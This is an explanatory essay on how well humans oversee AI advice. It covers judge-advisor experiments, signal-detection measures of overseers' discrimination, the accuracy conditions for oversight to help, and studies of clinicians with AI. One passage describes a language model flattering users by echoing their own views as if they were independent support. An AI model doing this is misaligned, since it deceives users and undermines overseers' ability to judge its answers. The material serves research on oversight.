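Evidence attached to an answer can have the same effect as length. *Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness* (2023) gave people AI explanations, retrieved passages or both to help them check claims. People without any help had low confidence throughout, which was appropriate because they were mostly guessing. People with help were confident when they judged correctly, but their confidence also averaged above 0.6 on a scale from 0 to 1 when they judged wrongly.

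### Agreement with the judge and among advisors

People also judge an advisor by whether the advisor agrees with them. In *Effects of distance between initial estimates and advice on advice utilization* (Schultze, Rakotoarisoa and Schulz-Hardt, 2015), 27 students estimated the distances between European capitals. They believed their advisor had ranked seventh out of 100 in an earlier round, but a computer generated the advice by raising or lowering each student's own estimate by 5% to 75%.

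When the advice was closest to their own estimate, the students kept that estimate about 80% of the time and became more confident in it. The gain in confidence shrank as the advice got further from the estimate, and disappeared at a distance of around 35% to 40%. The computer had no information about European geography, so advice close to a student's estimate was no evidence that the estimate was right. A second experiment, in which 31 students estimated the calories in foods, had much the same result.

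The students gave the most weight to advice that was moderately far from their own estimates, and less to advice that was very near or very far. Yaniv, by contrast, found that weight falls with distance. Schultze and colleagues note that Yaniv sorted advice into only three bands, which could have hidden a drop in weight for the nearest advice. The experiments also show that the weight of advice doesn't capture all of the advice's influence. A judge who keeps their estimate scores zero, as if they had ignored the advice, even when it has made them more confident in that estimate.

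Closeness is a useful cue only if the judge is usually right. When the advisor knows more, a gap between their estimates mostly reflects the judge's own error. In the earlier example, the judge and advisor have typical errors of 20 and 5, independent of each other. If their estimates differ by 40, the best guess is that about 38 of the difference comes from the judge's error and 2 from the advisor's.

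The same reasoning applies to answers that are either right or wrong. Suppose that a physician who is right in 36% of hard cases reviews a system that is right in 83%, that their errors are independent and that two wrong diagnoses never match. They will disagree in about 70 of every 100 cases, and the system will be right in 53 of those. If the physician rejects every diagnosis that differs from her own, she catches all 17 of the system's errors but throws out 53 of its 83 right answers. In this example, agreement would show that the system is right, but disagreement lowers the chance that it is right only from 83% to 76%, which is no reason to overrule it.

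A language model can make matters worse because it often has information about the user's views. If it has learned that people approve of answers that match their views, it can deliberately do what the computer did to the students and repeat people's own opinions to them as independent support. An overseer who wants to learn from the system's agreement should get its answer before revealing their own.

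Agreement among several advisors raises a similar problem. Schultze and colleagues describe an experiment by Yaniv, Choshen-Hillel and Milyavsky (2009) in which judges received three opinions. The experimenters drew these at random from earlier participants for some judges and picked opinions close to the judge's own for others. The second group got less information but more consensus, and they were much more likely to stick with their first answer. The experiment can't separate the effect of consensus from the effect of closeness, because the selected opinions were close both to each other and to the judge's own. Yaniv and Milyavsky (2007) found that judges with several advisors seemed to drop the opinions furthest from their own and average the rest.

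Agreement among advisors deserves more trust the more independently they reached their answers. If three advisors are each right 70% of the time on yes-or-no questions and make their mistakes independently, they are right 93% of the time when all three agree. If two of them copied the third, they are still right only 70% of the time. Three answers from one language model are much closer to copies than to independent answers. Models from different companies are more independent, but they have learned from much of the same text and may share its mistakes.

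### When the advisor declines to answer

An advisor who sometimes says "I don't know" gives the judge a cue that is missing from most judge-advisor experiments, where the advisor usually gives advice every time. The cue is useful if the advisor says "I don't know" when its answer would have been wrong. Both Gemini 4 Argon's "I don't know" responses and its answers are informative in this sense.

In *The Differential Effects of AI Abstention on Advice Acceptance*, Wolczynski, Liel and colleagues (2026) tested how people react to an AI advisor that sometimes withholds advice. Their 455 participants made eight personal finance decisions, each with two good options and two or three bad ones. Participants chose an option, saw a recommendation written by Claude Sonnet 4.5, and could then change their choice. One group got a recommendation every time. The other group read that the system would advise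 only when its input was likely to help, and on two of the middle decisions they saw "No advice available." The researchers compared how often each group switched to the recommended option in the last two decisions, when everyone received advice.

Among the 30% of participants who rated their own financial skills highest, abstention raised acceptance from 38.2% to 53.3%. Among the others, acceptance fell from 73.4% to 68.1%, a drop small enough to be chance. People's reactions to abstention depended on how good they thought they were, not on how accurate they had been before advice.

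Abstention seems to have kept the self-rated experts from tiring of the system's advice. On questions they had first gotten wrong, acceptance fell from 56.7% to 41.4% among experts who received constant advice, but held steady or rose slightly among those whose system sometimes abstained. Abstention didn't raise experts' confidence in the recommendations, which suggests they didn't take it as a sign of an honest advisor. They did find the task less mentally demanding, and Wolczynski and colleagues favor this as the explanation for the higher acceptance. By their own estimate, though, the lighter burden accounts for only about 2 of the 15 percentage points of the increase.

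The experiment couldn't show whether people use abstention well, because the system abstained at random, its advice was always sound, and the participants never learned whether they had chosen correctly. Accepting more of its advice was the right response here, but the same change could make an overseer worse when the advisor is sometimes wrong.

### Signs that belong to the answer

A better overseer would use titles and track records to decide how much trust to start with, and then look for signs that differ between this system's right and wrong answers. One such sign is evidence the overseer can check, such as a source they can open or a calculation they can redo. Having evidence there isn't enough, as the experiment on verifying claims showed. A check is worth making if a wrong answer would probably fail it. Citations help only if someone opens them, and finding that a source says something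 other than what was claimed is a strong sign of trouble.

Another sign is whether the system gives the same answer when the overseer rephrases the question in a fresh conversation. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a system which is right 80% of the time repeats 95% of its right answers and 50% of its wrong ones. The chance that its first answer is right rises to 88% if the system repeats it and falls to 29% if the system contradicts it. A contradiction is a good reason to stop and check more carefully, but a repeated answer justifies only a little extra trust, because a system can repeat its mistakes just as three copies of one advisor can share theirs.

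Kelly and colleagues' results give some support to this test. The five best models solved every family of questions at least once, so wherever they failed, they had also succeeded on the same question or a close variant. Asking again can expose such failures. But the questions were easy. On a hard question, a model may have learned a falsehood that it repeats however the overseer phrases the question. Kelly and colleagues also tested only models, so their results don't show whether people catch more errors by rephrasing.

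Whether overseers can be selected for skill at reading these signs depends on whether some people are reliably better at it than others. The experiments by Steyvers and colleagues and by Wolczynski and colleagues don't show whether they are. Wolczynski's experiment found that people differed in how readily they accepted advice, but all of the advice was sound. Steyvers's experiment gave each participant a discrimination score, but 40 questions are too few to rank individuals. If about half the answers are wrong, a person whose true score is 0.60 will often score anywhere from 0.51 to 0.69 by luck. To find out whether the differences are real, researchers would have to test the same people on a second set of answers and see whether the high scorers score high again.

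## Telling good advice from bad

However an overseer reads the signs, each answer ends in one of four outcomes.

| | Overseer accepts it | Overseer rejects it |
|---|---|---|
| **The answer is right** | Right answer kept | Underreliance |
| **The answer is wrong** | Overreliance | Error caught |

The overreliance rate is the share of wrong answers that the overseer accepts, and the underreliance rate is the share of right answers that the overseer rejects. Neither rate means much without the other, because an overseer can avoid all overreliance by rejecting everything. Researchers often report only one. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviewed 22 experiments on whether people rely on AI when they should. Thirteen reported overreliance and eight reported underreliance. The most common measure, used in 16, was the accuracy of the final decisions, which doesn't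 separate the two.

How often a person accepts advice is even less informative. *AI Reliance and Decision Quality* (Schoeffer, Jakubik and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of an AI system that makes ten yes-or-no recommendations, seven of them right. An overseer who accepts 70% of the recommendations gets all ten decisions right if the three they reverse are the wrong ones, but only four right if all three were correct.

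### Separating skill from agreement

A person who accepts a right answer may not have judged it at all, because they may have been about to give the same answer themselves. Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues (2023), in *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice*, get around this by borrowing the judge-advisor design, with a right-or-wrong answer in place of a numerical estimate. Only the cases where either the person's first answer or the AI's was right, but not both, count toward the score, which consists of two ratios:

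- **Relative AI reliance:** of the cases where the person started out wrong and the AI was right, the share in which the person switched to the right answer.
- **Relative self-reliance:** of the cases where the person started out right and the AI was wrong, the share in which the person stayed with the right answer.

Researchers tested this on 200 people, who judged whether 16 hotel reviews were genuine or fake with advice from an AI. The AI was normally right 86% of the time, but the researchers picked the reviews so that it was right on half of them. One group saw only the AI's verdict, while the other also saw the words that had influenced it.

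Without the highlighted words, people mostly kept their own answers, whether they were right or wrong. Relative AI reliance was 29.6%, meaning that people who were wrong switched 29.6% of the time and kept their answer the other 70.4%. Relative self-reliance was 71.9%, meaning that people who were right kept their answer 71.9% of the time. Schemmer and colleagues take the second figure as a sign that people could recognize wrong advice, but people kept their wrong answers almost as often. With the highlighted words, they kept 61.1% of their wrong answers and 69.5% of their right ones, which is at least a hint that they could tell good advice from bad, though the improvement only just reached statistical significance.

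The two ratios work less well when the AI is much stronger than the overseer. The physician in the earlier example is right in 36% of hard cases and reviews a system that is right in 83%. If their errors are independent, she is right and the system wrong in only about 6 cases out of 100, so her relative self-reliance would be calculated from very few cases. In about 11 others, both are wrong. If she suspects a problem in one of those and sends the case to a specialist, she has done her job as an overseer, but neither ratio includes this. For raters, and for overseers who can pass a case on, the plain rates of overreliance and underreliance are better measures.

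### Discrimination and readiness to reject

An overseer's two error rates depend on how well they can tell right answers from wrong ones and how suspicious they have to be before they reject an answer. Signal detection theory, a standard tool in the psychology of perception, separates these two factors. *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems* (Langer, Baum and Schlicker, 2024) applies it to people who oversee AI.

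We can model the overseer as feeling some suspicion about every answer and rejecting an answer when the suspicion passes a threshold. Wrong answers arouse more suspicion on average, but some right answers look odd and some wrong ones look fine. *Theoretical, Measured and Subjective Responsibility in Aided Decision Making* (2019) uses the simplest version of this model, in which suspicion follows one bell curve for right answers and another of the same width for wrong ones. The distance between the peaks, in standard deviations, is d′ ("d-prime"). It measures discrimination, the ability to tell right answers from wrong ones. A person with a d′ of 0 can't tell them apart at all.

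Let H be the share of wrong answers that the overseer rejects and F the share of right answers that the overseer rejects. Then

d′ = z(H) − z(F)

c = −½ × [z(H) + z(F)]

where z turns a share into a position on the standard bell curve, so that z(0.5) is 0 and z(0.84) is about 1. The second number, c, is the criterion. The higher it is, the more reluctant the person is to reject.

Suppose that three invented overseers each review 1,000 answers to yes-or-no questions from a system that is right 80% of the time.

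| Overseer | Wrong answers rejected (of 200) | Right answers rejected (of 800) | Total rejected | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 140 | 60 | 200 | 1.96 | 0.46 |
| Ben | 40 | 160 | 200 | 0 | 0.84 |
| Chloe | 72 | 8 | 80 | 1.97 | 1.34 |

Ana and Ben override the system equally often, so a manager who tracked only their override rates would rate them the same. But Ben rejects a fifth of the right answers and a fifth of the wrong ones, which is no better than rejecting at random. The questions are yes-or-no, so reversing a wrong answer makes it right. Ana raises accuracy from 80% to 88%, and Ben lowers it to 68%. Chloe catches about half as many errors as Ana, though she is just as good at telling right answers from wrong ones. She could match Ana's results if her manager asked her to reject more answers, but Ben couldn't match them by changing how often he rejects.

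A developer who knows that a rater is strict or lenient can likewise adjust for it when using the verdicts, but can't do this for a rater like Ben.

Changing what an AI displays often seems to affect how readily people follow its advice, but not how well they tell good advice from bad. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (Mishra, Holstein and colleagues, 2026), 240 people judged used-car prices with help from an AI that used both photographs and technical specifications and was right 75% of the time. Some participants also saw the AI's conclusions from the photographs alone and from the specifications alone. When the two conclusions matched, people followed the advice more, although the researchers had chosen the cars so that the advice was equally likely to be right whether or not they matched. Seeing the conclusions conflict didn't change people's decisions.

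Benk and Miller (2026), in *Same Performance, Hidden Bias*, measured both quantities. They showed 290 people sets of 16 words and asked whether a given theme was present. Some participants received recommendations based on GPT-4 outputs that were right 70% of the time, others could explore the evidence without a recommendation, and a control group had no help. People who received recommendations needed less evidence before they said the theme was present, but d′ did not differ between the groups. Participants who knew more about this kind of puzzle had a higher d′, but their threshold shifted as much as anyone's. In this study, d′ measured how well people found themes, which isn't quite the same as how well they spotted the AI's mistakes, and each person solved only 20 puzzles. Still, the results are a reason not to assume that a knowledgeable overseer will also hold a steady standard.

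A test of overseers therefore has to count false alarms as well as catches. Peh, Dodgson and colleagues (2026), who are developing a commercial test of how well people work with AI, point out in *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* that a test which scores only the errors caught rewards suspicion. They put true but surprising statements alongside the false ones and mark candidates down for changing the true ones. They also deal with perfect scores, because someone who catches all five errors in a short test has an H of 1, which makes d′ infinite. The usual remedy adds half a catch to the count and one error to the total, so five out of five becomes 5.5 out of 6, or 92%.

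### When an overseer improves on the AI alone

Whether Ana's skill is enough depends on how good the system is. Let p be the system's accuracy. Let h be the share of its wrong answers that the overseer catches and fixes, and f the share of its right answers that the overseer rejects and replaces with wrong ones. Final accuracy has two parts, the right answers that survive and the wrong answers that the overseer repairs:

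final accuracy = p(1 − f) + (1 − p)h

This is higher than p only when (1 − p)h is greater than pf, or

h ÷ f > p ÷ (1 − p)

In Schoeffer and colleagues' plainer statement of the same condition, the overseer must reverse more wrong answers than right ones. That gets harder as the system improves, because there are fewer wrong answers to find and more right ones to reverse by mistake. When the system is right 80% of the time, the share of wrong answers the overseer catches must be more than 4 times the share of right answers they reject. At 95% it must be more than 19 times as high, and at 99% more than 99 times.

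Suppose an AI system is right 95% of the time, and its overseer corrects 40% of its wrong answers but makes 5% of its right answers wrong. Out of 2,000 answers, she corrects 40 of the 100 wrong ones and makes 95 of the 1,900 right ones wrong, so accuracy falls from 95% to 92.25%. If she still corrected 40 but made only 19 right answers wrong, or 1%, accuracy would rise to 96.05%.

She has to get better at telling right answers from wrong ones, not just reject fewer. On yes-or-no questions, where catching an error also fixes it, her d′, a measure of that ability, is 1.39. Someone who fixes 40% of errors and spoils 1% of correct answers has a d′ of 2.07. If she raised her threshold for rejecting answers until she spoiled only 1% of correct ones, she would catch only about 17.5% of errors, and accuracy would be 94.9%, slightly below that of the system alone.

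The condition also limits how often an overseer can usefully intervene. If a system is wrong 10% of the time, anyone who reverses more than 20% of its answers must reverse more right ones than wrong ones, however skilled they are. Schoeffer and colleagues find that an overseer who accepts fewer than 80% of the recommendations from a system with 90% accuracy can never beat the system. For a system that is 99% accurate, the limit is 2 reversals per 100 answers.

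When a question has more than two possible answers, an overseer can reject a wrong answer without finding the right one. The physician in the first section who rejected 40 of the system's 52 wrong diagnoses replaced only 15 of them with correct ones. Her h is therefore 15 out of 52, or 29%, and her f is 60 out of 252, or 24%. The ratio is about 1.2, and she would have needed 4.8.

A short test can make an overseer look better at telling good advice from bad than they are. Schoeffer and colleagues calculate that if an AI makes ten recommendations and seven are right, a person who accepts seven at random still has an 18% chance of making more correct decisions than the AI.

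### What happens when people work with AI

Experiments suggest that people usually fail to meet the condition when the AI is more capable than they are. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined 370 results from 106 experiments that measured the performance of people alone, the AI alone and the two together. In over 95% of the systems, a person made the final decision after seeing the AI's input, so the arrangement was fairly close to oversight. The differences are given in Hedges' g, which expresses the gap between two averages in standard deviations. By convention, 0.2 is small and 0.5 is medium.

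On average, people working with AI did better than people alone (g = 0.64), but worse than whichever of the two was better alone (g = −0.23). The combination beat both when people were better than the AI (g = 0.46), but did worse than the AI alone when the AI was better (g = −0.54).

Two tasks from one of the studies illustrate the split. An AI that detected fake hotel reviews was right 73% of the time, people alone 55%, and people with the AI 69%. On a bird identification task, the AI was also right 73% of the time, but people alone were right 81% of the time and people with the AI 90%. Because the AI was equally accurate on both tasks, the overseers needed the same ratio of catches to false rejections, about 2.7. They reached it only with the birds. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are better at a task than the AI are also better at deciding when to trust it, which would mean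 that oversight works best where it is needed least. The comparison can't prove their explanation, since the tasks also differed in other ways.

The experiments dated from 2020 to mid-2023 and mostly involved older kinds of AI. The same researchers have since built a self-updating version, *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026), in which AI agents find the studies and extract the results. It covers only generative AI, and its October release draws on 1,955 results from 420 papers. People with AI again did better than people alone (g = 0.53) but worse than whichever did better alone, the people or the AI (g = −0.35). The second figure comes from only 171 results, because few studies had tested the AI alone, and it shrinks to −0.20 without the outliers. The tasks also go well beyond accepting or rejecting answers. Still, the same pattern appeared with generative AI in an almost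 entirely different set of studies, and I know of no good reason to expect it to disappear as AI gets stronger.

### Rare errors and wandering attention

As a system improves, its overseer sees fewer errors, and people are worse at finding things that seldom appear. Psychologists call this the low-prevalence effect. In a simulated baggage search by Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005), people missed 7% of the targets when half of the images contained one, and 30% when only one image in a hundred did. Looking for an object in a picture differs from looking for a mistake in an argument, so the size of the effect may not carry over to AI answers.

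Signal detection theory predicts part of the effect even in a perfectly sensible person. Someone who wants to be right as often as possible should reject an answer only if it looks at least p ÷ (1 − p) times as typical of a wrong answer as of a right one. That factor is the break-even ratio again. The table shows the results for an overseer who answers yes-or-no questions, sets the best threshold for each system, and has a d′ of 2, slightly better than Ana's.

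| System's accuracy | Errors missed | Right answers rejected | Final accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 16% | 16% | 84% |
| 80% | 38% | 4.5% | 88.8% |
| 95% | 68% | 0.7% | 96.0% |
| 99% | 90% | 0.05% | 99.05% |

The overseer's ability to tell good advice from bad is the same in every row. With the best system, she lets nine errors in ten through, which is the right policy if only accuracy counts. So a high miss rate doesn't prove that an overseer is careless, and paying her for accuracy would only encourage her to let more errors through.

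Overseers also get tired and bored. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026) lists lapses of attention and motivation among the reasons people can miss signs of trouble. In workshops described in *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (Faas, Kerstan and colleagues, 2025), psychologists and computer scientists had 20 minutes to check how an AI had graded 82 student answers, less than 15 seconds per answer. Many tried to check every answer and found this ineffective and frustrating. The workshops were small and didn't measure how many errors people caught.

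People differ in how long they can concentrate on a monotonous task. To see how much this could matter, suppose that two overseers of the 95% accurate system both fix 40% of the errors and spoil 1% of the right answers when they pay attention, and accept everything when they don't. One pays attention to 95% of the answers and the other to 60%. The first fixes 38% of all errors and the second 24%. The second also spoils fewer right answers, so both have the same ratio of errors fixed to right answers spoiled. He still improves on the system's accuracy, but by only 0.6 percentage points instead of 1.

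Lapses in an overseer's attention are hard to notice from the outside. If a system is right 99% of the time, an overseer who approves 100 answers without reading them has a 37% chance of approving no errors. Ordinary work records don't help much. Five hundred answers contain about five errors, and an overseer who catches only half of all errors has a 19% chance of catching at least four of those five. An employer needs more errors than a good system makes to find out who stays alert, which is one reason to plant errors among the answers.

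### When a less accurate overseer is worth keeping

An overseer who lowers a system's average accuracy can still improve it by preventing the most harmful mistakes, because some mistakes are much worse than others. A programmer may lose half an hour when the overseer rejects a safe piece of code, but accepting a dangerous one may expose every customer's records.

Let M be the harm done by accepting a wrong answer and R the harm done by rejecting a right one. The overseer is worth having when the harm prevented exceeds the harm added, (1 − p)hM > pfR, so the condition becomes

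h ÷ f > [p ÷ (1 − p)] × (R ÷ M)

The overseer who fixed 40% of errors and spoiled 5% of right answers has a ratio of 8. With a 95% accurate system, she needed a ratio of 19 to break even, so she lowered accuracy by almost three percentage points. She is still worth keeping if a missed error does more than about 2.4 times as much harm as a false rejection. With a 99% accurate system, that threshold rises to about 12 times.

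The overseer should also reject answers on weaker evidence when missed errors do more harm, according to the formula that Peh and colleagues give for the best threshold. Suppose the overseer with a d′ of 2 reviews 2,000 answers from the 95% accurate system, and a false rejection does 1 unit of harm while a missed error does 19. Accepting every answer would do 1,900 units of harm. Setting her threshold to maximize accuracy would reduce that to about 1,300. If she instead sets it to minimize harm, she catches 84% of the errors and rejects 16% of the right answers, which reduces the total to about 600. She then prevents about two-thirds of the harm, even though her accuracy is 84%, eleven points below the system's.

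None of this helps Ben, because a person with a d′ of 0 rejects right and wrong answers at the same rate, which makes the ratio of the two rates 1. Such a person can meet the condition only when missed errors are so harmful that sending every answer for a second review would be even better, and that doesn't require an overseer.

The harm in the formula also has to be the harm from the errors that a particular overseer catches. Someone who corrects 40 spelling mistakes in a batch of medical summaries but misses the one wrong dose has a high catch rate without having protected any patients.

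## What domain knowledge contributes

An overseer has to know roughly what the right dose would be to notice a wrong one in a medical summary. Subject knowledge can help in three ways. The overseer may be able to solve the problem alone and compare answers. They may recognize a flaw even if they could never have produced the answer. And they may know where flaws tend to occur, and so where to look. Most of the evidence on how much this knowledge helps comes from medicine, where researchers have often given the same advice to people with different amounts of training.

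### Experts and novices with good advice

People who know less usually gain more from good advice. *Human-AI interaction in skin cancer diagnosis* (Krakowski, Kim and colleagues, 2024) pooled ten studies in which clinicians made diagnoses with and without AI.

| | Cancers caught, alone → with AI | Harmless lesions cleared, alone → with AI |
|---|---|---|
| Dermatologists | 81.8% → 86.5% | 79.2% → 87.2% |
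| Residents and interns | 77.8% → 85.4% | 80.1% → 87.6% |
| Other clinicians and medical students | 66.3% → 79.3% | 70.1% → 80.9% |

With AI, the least specialized group did about as well as dermatologists without it, but worse than dermatologists with it. *How is Artificial Intelligence Transforming the Skin Cancer Screening Pathway?* reports another estimate, in which AI lifted generalists above the experts. The share of cancers that generalists caught rose from 64.6% to 92.5%, while the share that expert dermatologists caught rose from 84.2% to 86.3%. But the generalists also raised more false alarms with AI, and the experts didn't, so some of the generalists' gain may have come from a greater readiness to call a lesion cancerous.

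Studies can also exaggerate how much novices gain. A radiologist who has an unlucky run without AI will look unskilled, then seem to improve with AI even if the AI did nothing. *Heterogeneity and predictors of the effects of AI assistance on radiologists* (Yu, Moehring and colleagues, 2024) avoided this by measuring each radiologist's skill on one set of patients and the benefit from AI on another. The 140 radiologists in the study estimated the probability of 15 findings on chest X-rays. When the researchers used the same patients for both measurements, weaker radiologists appeared to benefit significantly more, but the relationship was no longer significant with separate patients.

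Years of experience, a specialty in chest radiology and previous use of AI tools didn't predict how much radiologists benefited either. Yu and colleagues combined the three into one prediction and split the radiologists by it. The half predicted to benefit more reduced its error by 0.07 points on a 100-point scale, and the other half by 0.09. The benefit did vary between radiologists, though. After a correction for measurement noise, the half that benefited most reduced its error by 0.47 points, while the other half's error rose by 0.36.

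Radiologists who were more accurate without AI were also more accurate with it. An employer who wants the best final diagnoses should therefore hire the radiologist who is more accurate without AI, even though nobody can predict from her record how much the AI will help her.

The average benefit is also a poor measure of who catches the AI's failures, because large failures were too rare to affect it much. The AI's prediction was off by less than 20 points in 176,130 of the radiologists' judgments and by more than 80 points in only 371. In those 371, the AI's advice increased the radiologists' error by about 17 points.

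### Experts and novices with wrong advice

Researchers can only see who resists bad advice if they supply enough of it. In *Do as AI say* (2021), Gaube, Suresh and colleagues showed chest X-rays to 138 radiologists and to 127 physicians in internal and emergency medicine, who have less training in reading them. Each physician saw eight cases, six with accurate advice and two with inaccurate. Human experts prepared all the advice, but the researchers told some participants that it came from an AI.

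The radiologists were better at sensing when advice was wrong. They rated wrong advice one point lower than right advice, while the other physicians rated it only 0.4 points lower. But wrong advice lowered both groups' accuracy by about the same amount compared with right advice, 40 percentage points for the radiologists and 38 for the other physicians. The radiologists did better overall because they were more accurate when the advice was right. The published figures imply that they reached the right diagnosis about 50% of the time despite wrong advice, and the other physicians about 38%.

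Gaube and colleagues also report that 28% of the radiologists resisted both pieces of wrong advice and 28% resisted neither. They treat this as evidence that individuals differ widely, but two cases per person can't show that. If every radiologist had the same 50% chance of resisting each piece, luck alone would put 25% in each group.

Experience made a larger difference in *Automation Bias in Mammography*, by Dratsch, Chen and colleagues. In this study, 27 radiologists rated how suspicious 50 mammograms looked, with suggestions from what they believed was an AI. The first ten suggestions were correct, which gave the radiologists a reason to trust the system, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

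| Radiologists' experience | Correct ratings with right advice | Correct ratings with wrong advice |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Experience hardly mattered when the AI's advice was right, but when it was wrong, the most experienced radiologists were correct more than twice as often as the least experienced. If these accuracy rates stayed the same whatever the AI's error rate, the most experienced group would be 9.5 percentage points more accurate overall than the least experienced with an AI that was wrong 30% of the time. With an AI that was wrong 1% of the time, the gap would be under three points. So a hospital that compared its radiologists' average accuracy when they used a good AI would see little reason to pay for experience, even if its experienced staff caught far more of the AI's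 mistakes.

Neither experiment had a group without advice, so neither shows whether experts would have done better alone. Tschandl, Rinner and colleagues (2020) made that comparison in *Human–computer collaboration for skin cancer recognition*. They took cases that an AI had diagnosed correctly and changed its output to favor a random wrong diagnosis. Tschandl, Rinner and Kittler report in *Human and artificial intelligence make a great team* that both novices and experts were less accurate with the altered output than they had been alone. They suggest that the trust people need to benefit from good advice also exposes them to bad advice.

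In a few cases, experience has completely protected people from an AI's mistakes. *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography* tested nine readers of brain scans. When an AI wrongly flagged a harmless feature as an aneurysm, the share of scans that inexperienced readers rated as unremarkable fell from 63% to 23%. Among moderately experienced readers it fell from 60% to 47%, and among very experienced readers it stayed at 63%. But each percentage comes from only 30 readings.

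### What still helps when the AI is better

An overseer's own ability to solve the problem becomes less useful as the AI improves. It helps only when the overseer is right and the AI is wrong, which was about 6 cases in 100 for the physician in the earlier example. In practice, even experts who could get more answers right by copying a stronger advisor often don't copy it.

In *Towards accurate differential diagnosis with large language models*, McDuff, Schaekermann and colleagues (2025) asked 20 clinicians to list possible diagnoses for 302 difficult published cases. Their lists contained the right diagnosis 34% of the time without help, 44% with search engines and other references, and 52% with AMIE, a language model that Google had built for diagnosis. AMIE's own lists contained it 59% of the time, although the clinicians saw images and tables that AMIE didn't. In 11 cases, clinicians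 dropped a correct diagnosis from their list after consulting AMIE. In *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, an earlier randomized trial by Goh, Gallo and colleagues (2024), access to GPT-4 didn't significantly improve physicians' diagnostic reasoning, although GPT-4 alone scored 16 percentage points higher than physicians with conventional resources.

Information that the AI lacks is an exception, because an overseer who has it can correct a much more skilled system. Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026), in *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, gave 227 radiologists chest X-rays with or without AI predictions, and with or without the patient's clinical history, which the AI hadn't seen. The histories improved the radiologists' average performance, but the AI predictions didn't, even though the AI was more accurate than 78% of the radiologists. This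 advantage comes from having the information, though, and disappears if someone gives the AI the same records.

The ability to recognize a flaw lasts longer. In *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy* (Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues, 2026), 101 American radiologists, most of them advised by GPT-4, diagnosed 20 cases. The model alone was more accurate than any group of radiologists, with or without its help. Yet the 23 radiologists who saw its step-by-step reasoning disagreed with 70% of its wrong diagnoses and only 6% to 9% of its right ones. That is a d′ of about 2, as good as Ana's in the earlier example.

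The model was right in 80% of cases, so they could have beaten it by replacing its wrong diagnoses with right ones. Their final accuracy was lower than the model's, which implies that they corrected at most about half of the wrong diagnoses they rejected. They could often tell that a diagnosis was wrong without knowing the correct one, which is enough for a rater but not for a doctor who has to treat the patient alone. The estimate of half is based on only four wrong diagnoses, and GPT-4 is several generations old. A newer model's mistakes may be harder to recognize.

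Domain knowledge also helps an overseer choose where to look for flaws. Suppose an AI's answer has 20 steps, one of them wrong, and the overseer has time to check five. If she checks the faulty step, she recognizes the error 80% of the time. If she picks steps at random, she catches the error 20% of the time, and perfect recognition would raise this only to 25%. If she knows the subject's usual pitfalls well enough to include the faulty step 60% of the time, she catches the error 48% of the time with the same 80% recognition rate.

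Gaube and colleagues included two cases that depended on such pitfalls. Readers of chest X-rays often miss disease behind the heart and at the tops of the lungs, and in both cases the wrong advice did a lot of damage. A radiologist who knows this can check those areas whatever the advice is. But advice can also draw attention away from the problem. In a study described by AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography*, AI prompts that missed a cancer reduced the share of cancers readers caught from 71% to 39%. Eye tracking showed the readers also looked at those cases less.

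Knowing where flaws occur should stay useful with a stronger AI if the AI fails in the same places as people do, but it may fail in different ones. Subject experts know where their students and colleagues go wrong, but a language model can make less familiar mistakes, such as solving a hard problem and then miscounting the mugs in a picture. To learn an AI's weak spots, an overseer probably needs experience with that system and feedback on its mistakes. Yu and colleagues found that general experience with AI tools was no substitute, at least for predicting who would benefit.

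### Can expertise hurt?

Domain knowledge can plausibly make an overseer worse at using advice from a more capable AI. Yaniv's better-informed students discounted the advice that differed most from their own answers, which is a bad habit when the advisor knows more. Wolczynski and colleagues cite earlier work in which experienced radiologists were more likely to ignore correct AI advice, especially when it contradicted their first diagnosis. Agarwal and colleagues found that AI predictions helped radiologists who were uncertain and harmed those who were confident. On average, the radiologists gave the AI's predictions too little weight.

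But stubbornness can't explain the harm, because Agarwal and colleagues show mathematically that if radiologists' only mistake were giving the AI too little weight, its predictions would still improve their diagnoses. The harm came from treating the AI's prediction as independent of their own reading when both were based on the same X-ray. Suppose a radiologist starts with even odds of disease, sees a faint shadow and raises the odds to 3 to 1. An AI that has detected the same shadow also gives 3 to 1. If the two judgments were independent evidence, the combined odds would be 9 to 1, or a 90% chance of disease. But there is only one shadow, so the chance is still 75%. A novice could make the same mistake, and the experiment included no novices for comparison.

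The finding that experts gain little from AI has other explanations. In *Performance of Large Language Models in Diagnosing Rare Hematologic Diseases*, advice from language models improved the diagnoses of less-experienced physicians but not specialists. The specialists may have dismissed good advice or already known the answers. The second explanation fits *Non-task expert physicians benefit from correct explainable AI advice when reviewing X-rays*, where the radiologists got most cases right and had little room to improve. In Wolczynski and colleagues' experiment, the "experts" who resisted sound advice were people who rated their own skills highly, which an overseer can do without having the knowledge to justify it.

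The opposite view is that expertise is indispensable. According to research summarized in *Invisible Saboteurs* (2025), language models often fail to help novices in machine learning because novices struggle to ask good questions, pick out what is relevant in the reply and verify it. Some evidence suggests that medical students and junior doctors, who know far more about their field than such novices do, also make worse use of AI than their seniors. In *Diagnostic accuracy of AI-assisted versus independent physician interpretation for bone fractures*, a meta-analysis, junior doctors using AI were less accurate than senior ones once the analysis accounted for the type of scan. Without that adjustment, the difference wasn't significant.

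Expertise is not sufficient for good oversight. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* tested 44 physicians in Pakistan who had taken a 20-hour course on using AI critically. They could consult ChatGPT-4o's recommendations on six cases, but for half of the physicians, the researchers had planted errors in three of the recommendations. That group scored 14 percentage points lower than the other after statistical adjustment. If the flawed cases account for the whole difference, the loss on those cases averaged about 28 points.

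### Is knowledge a minimum requirement?

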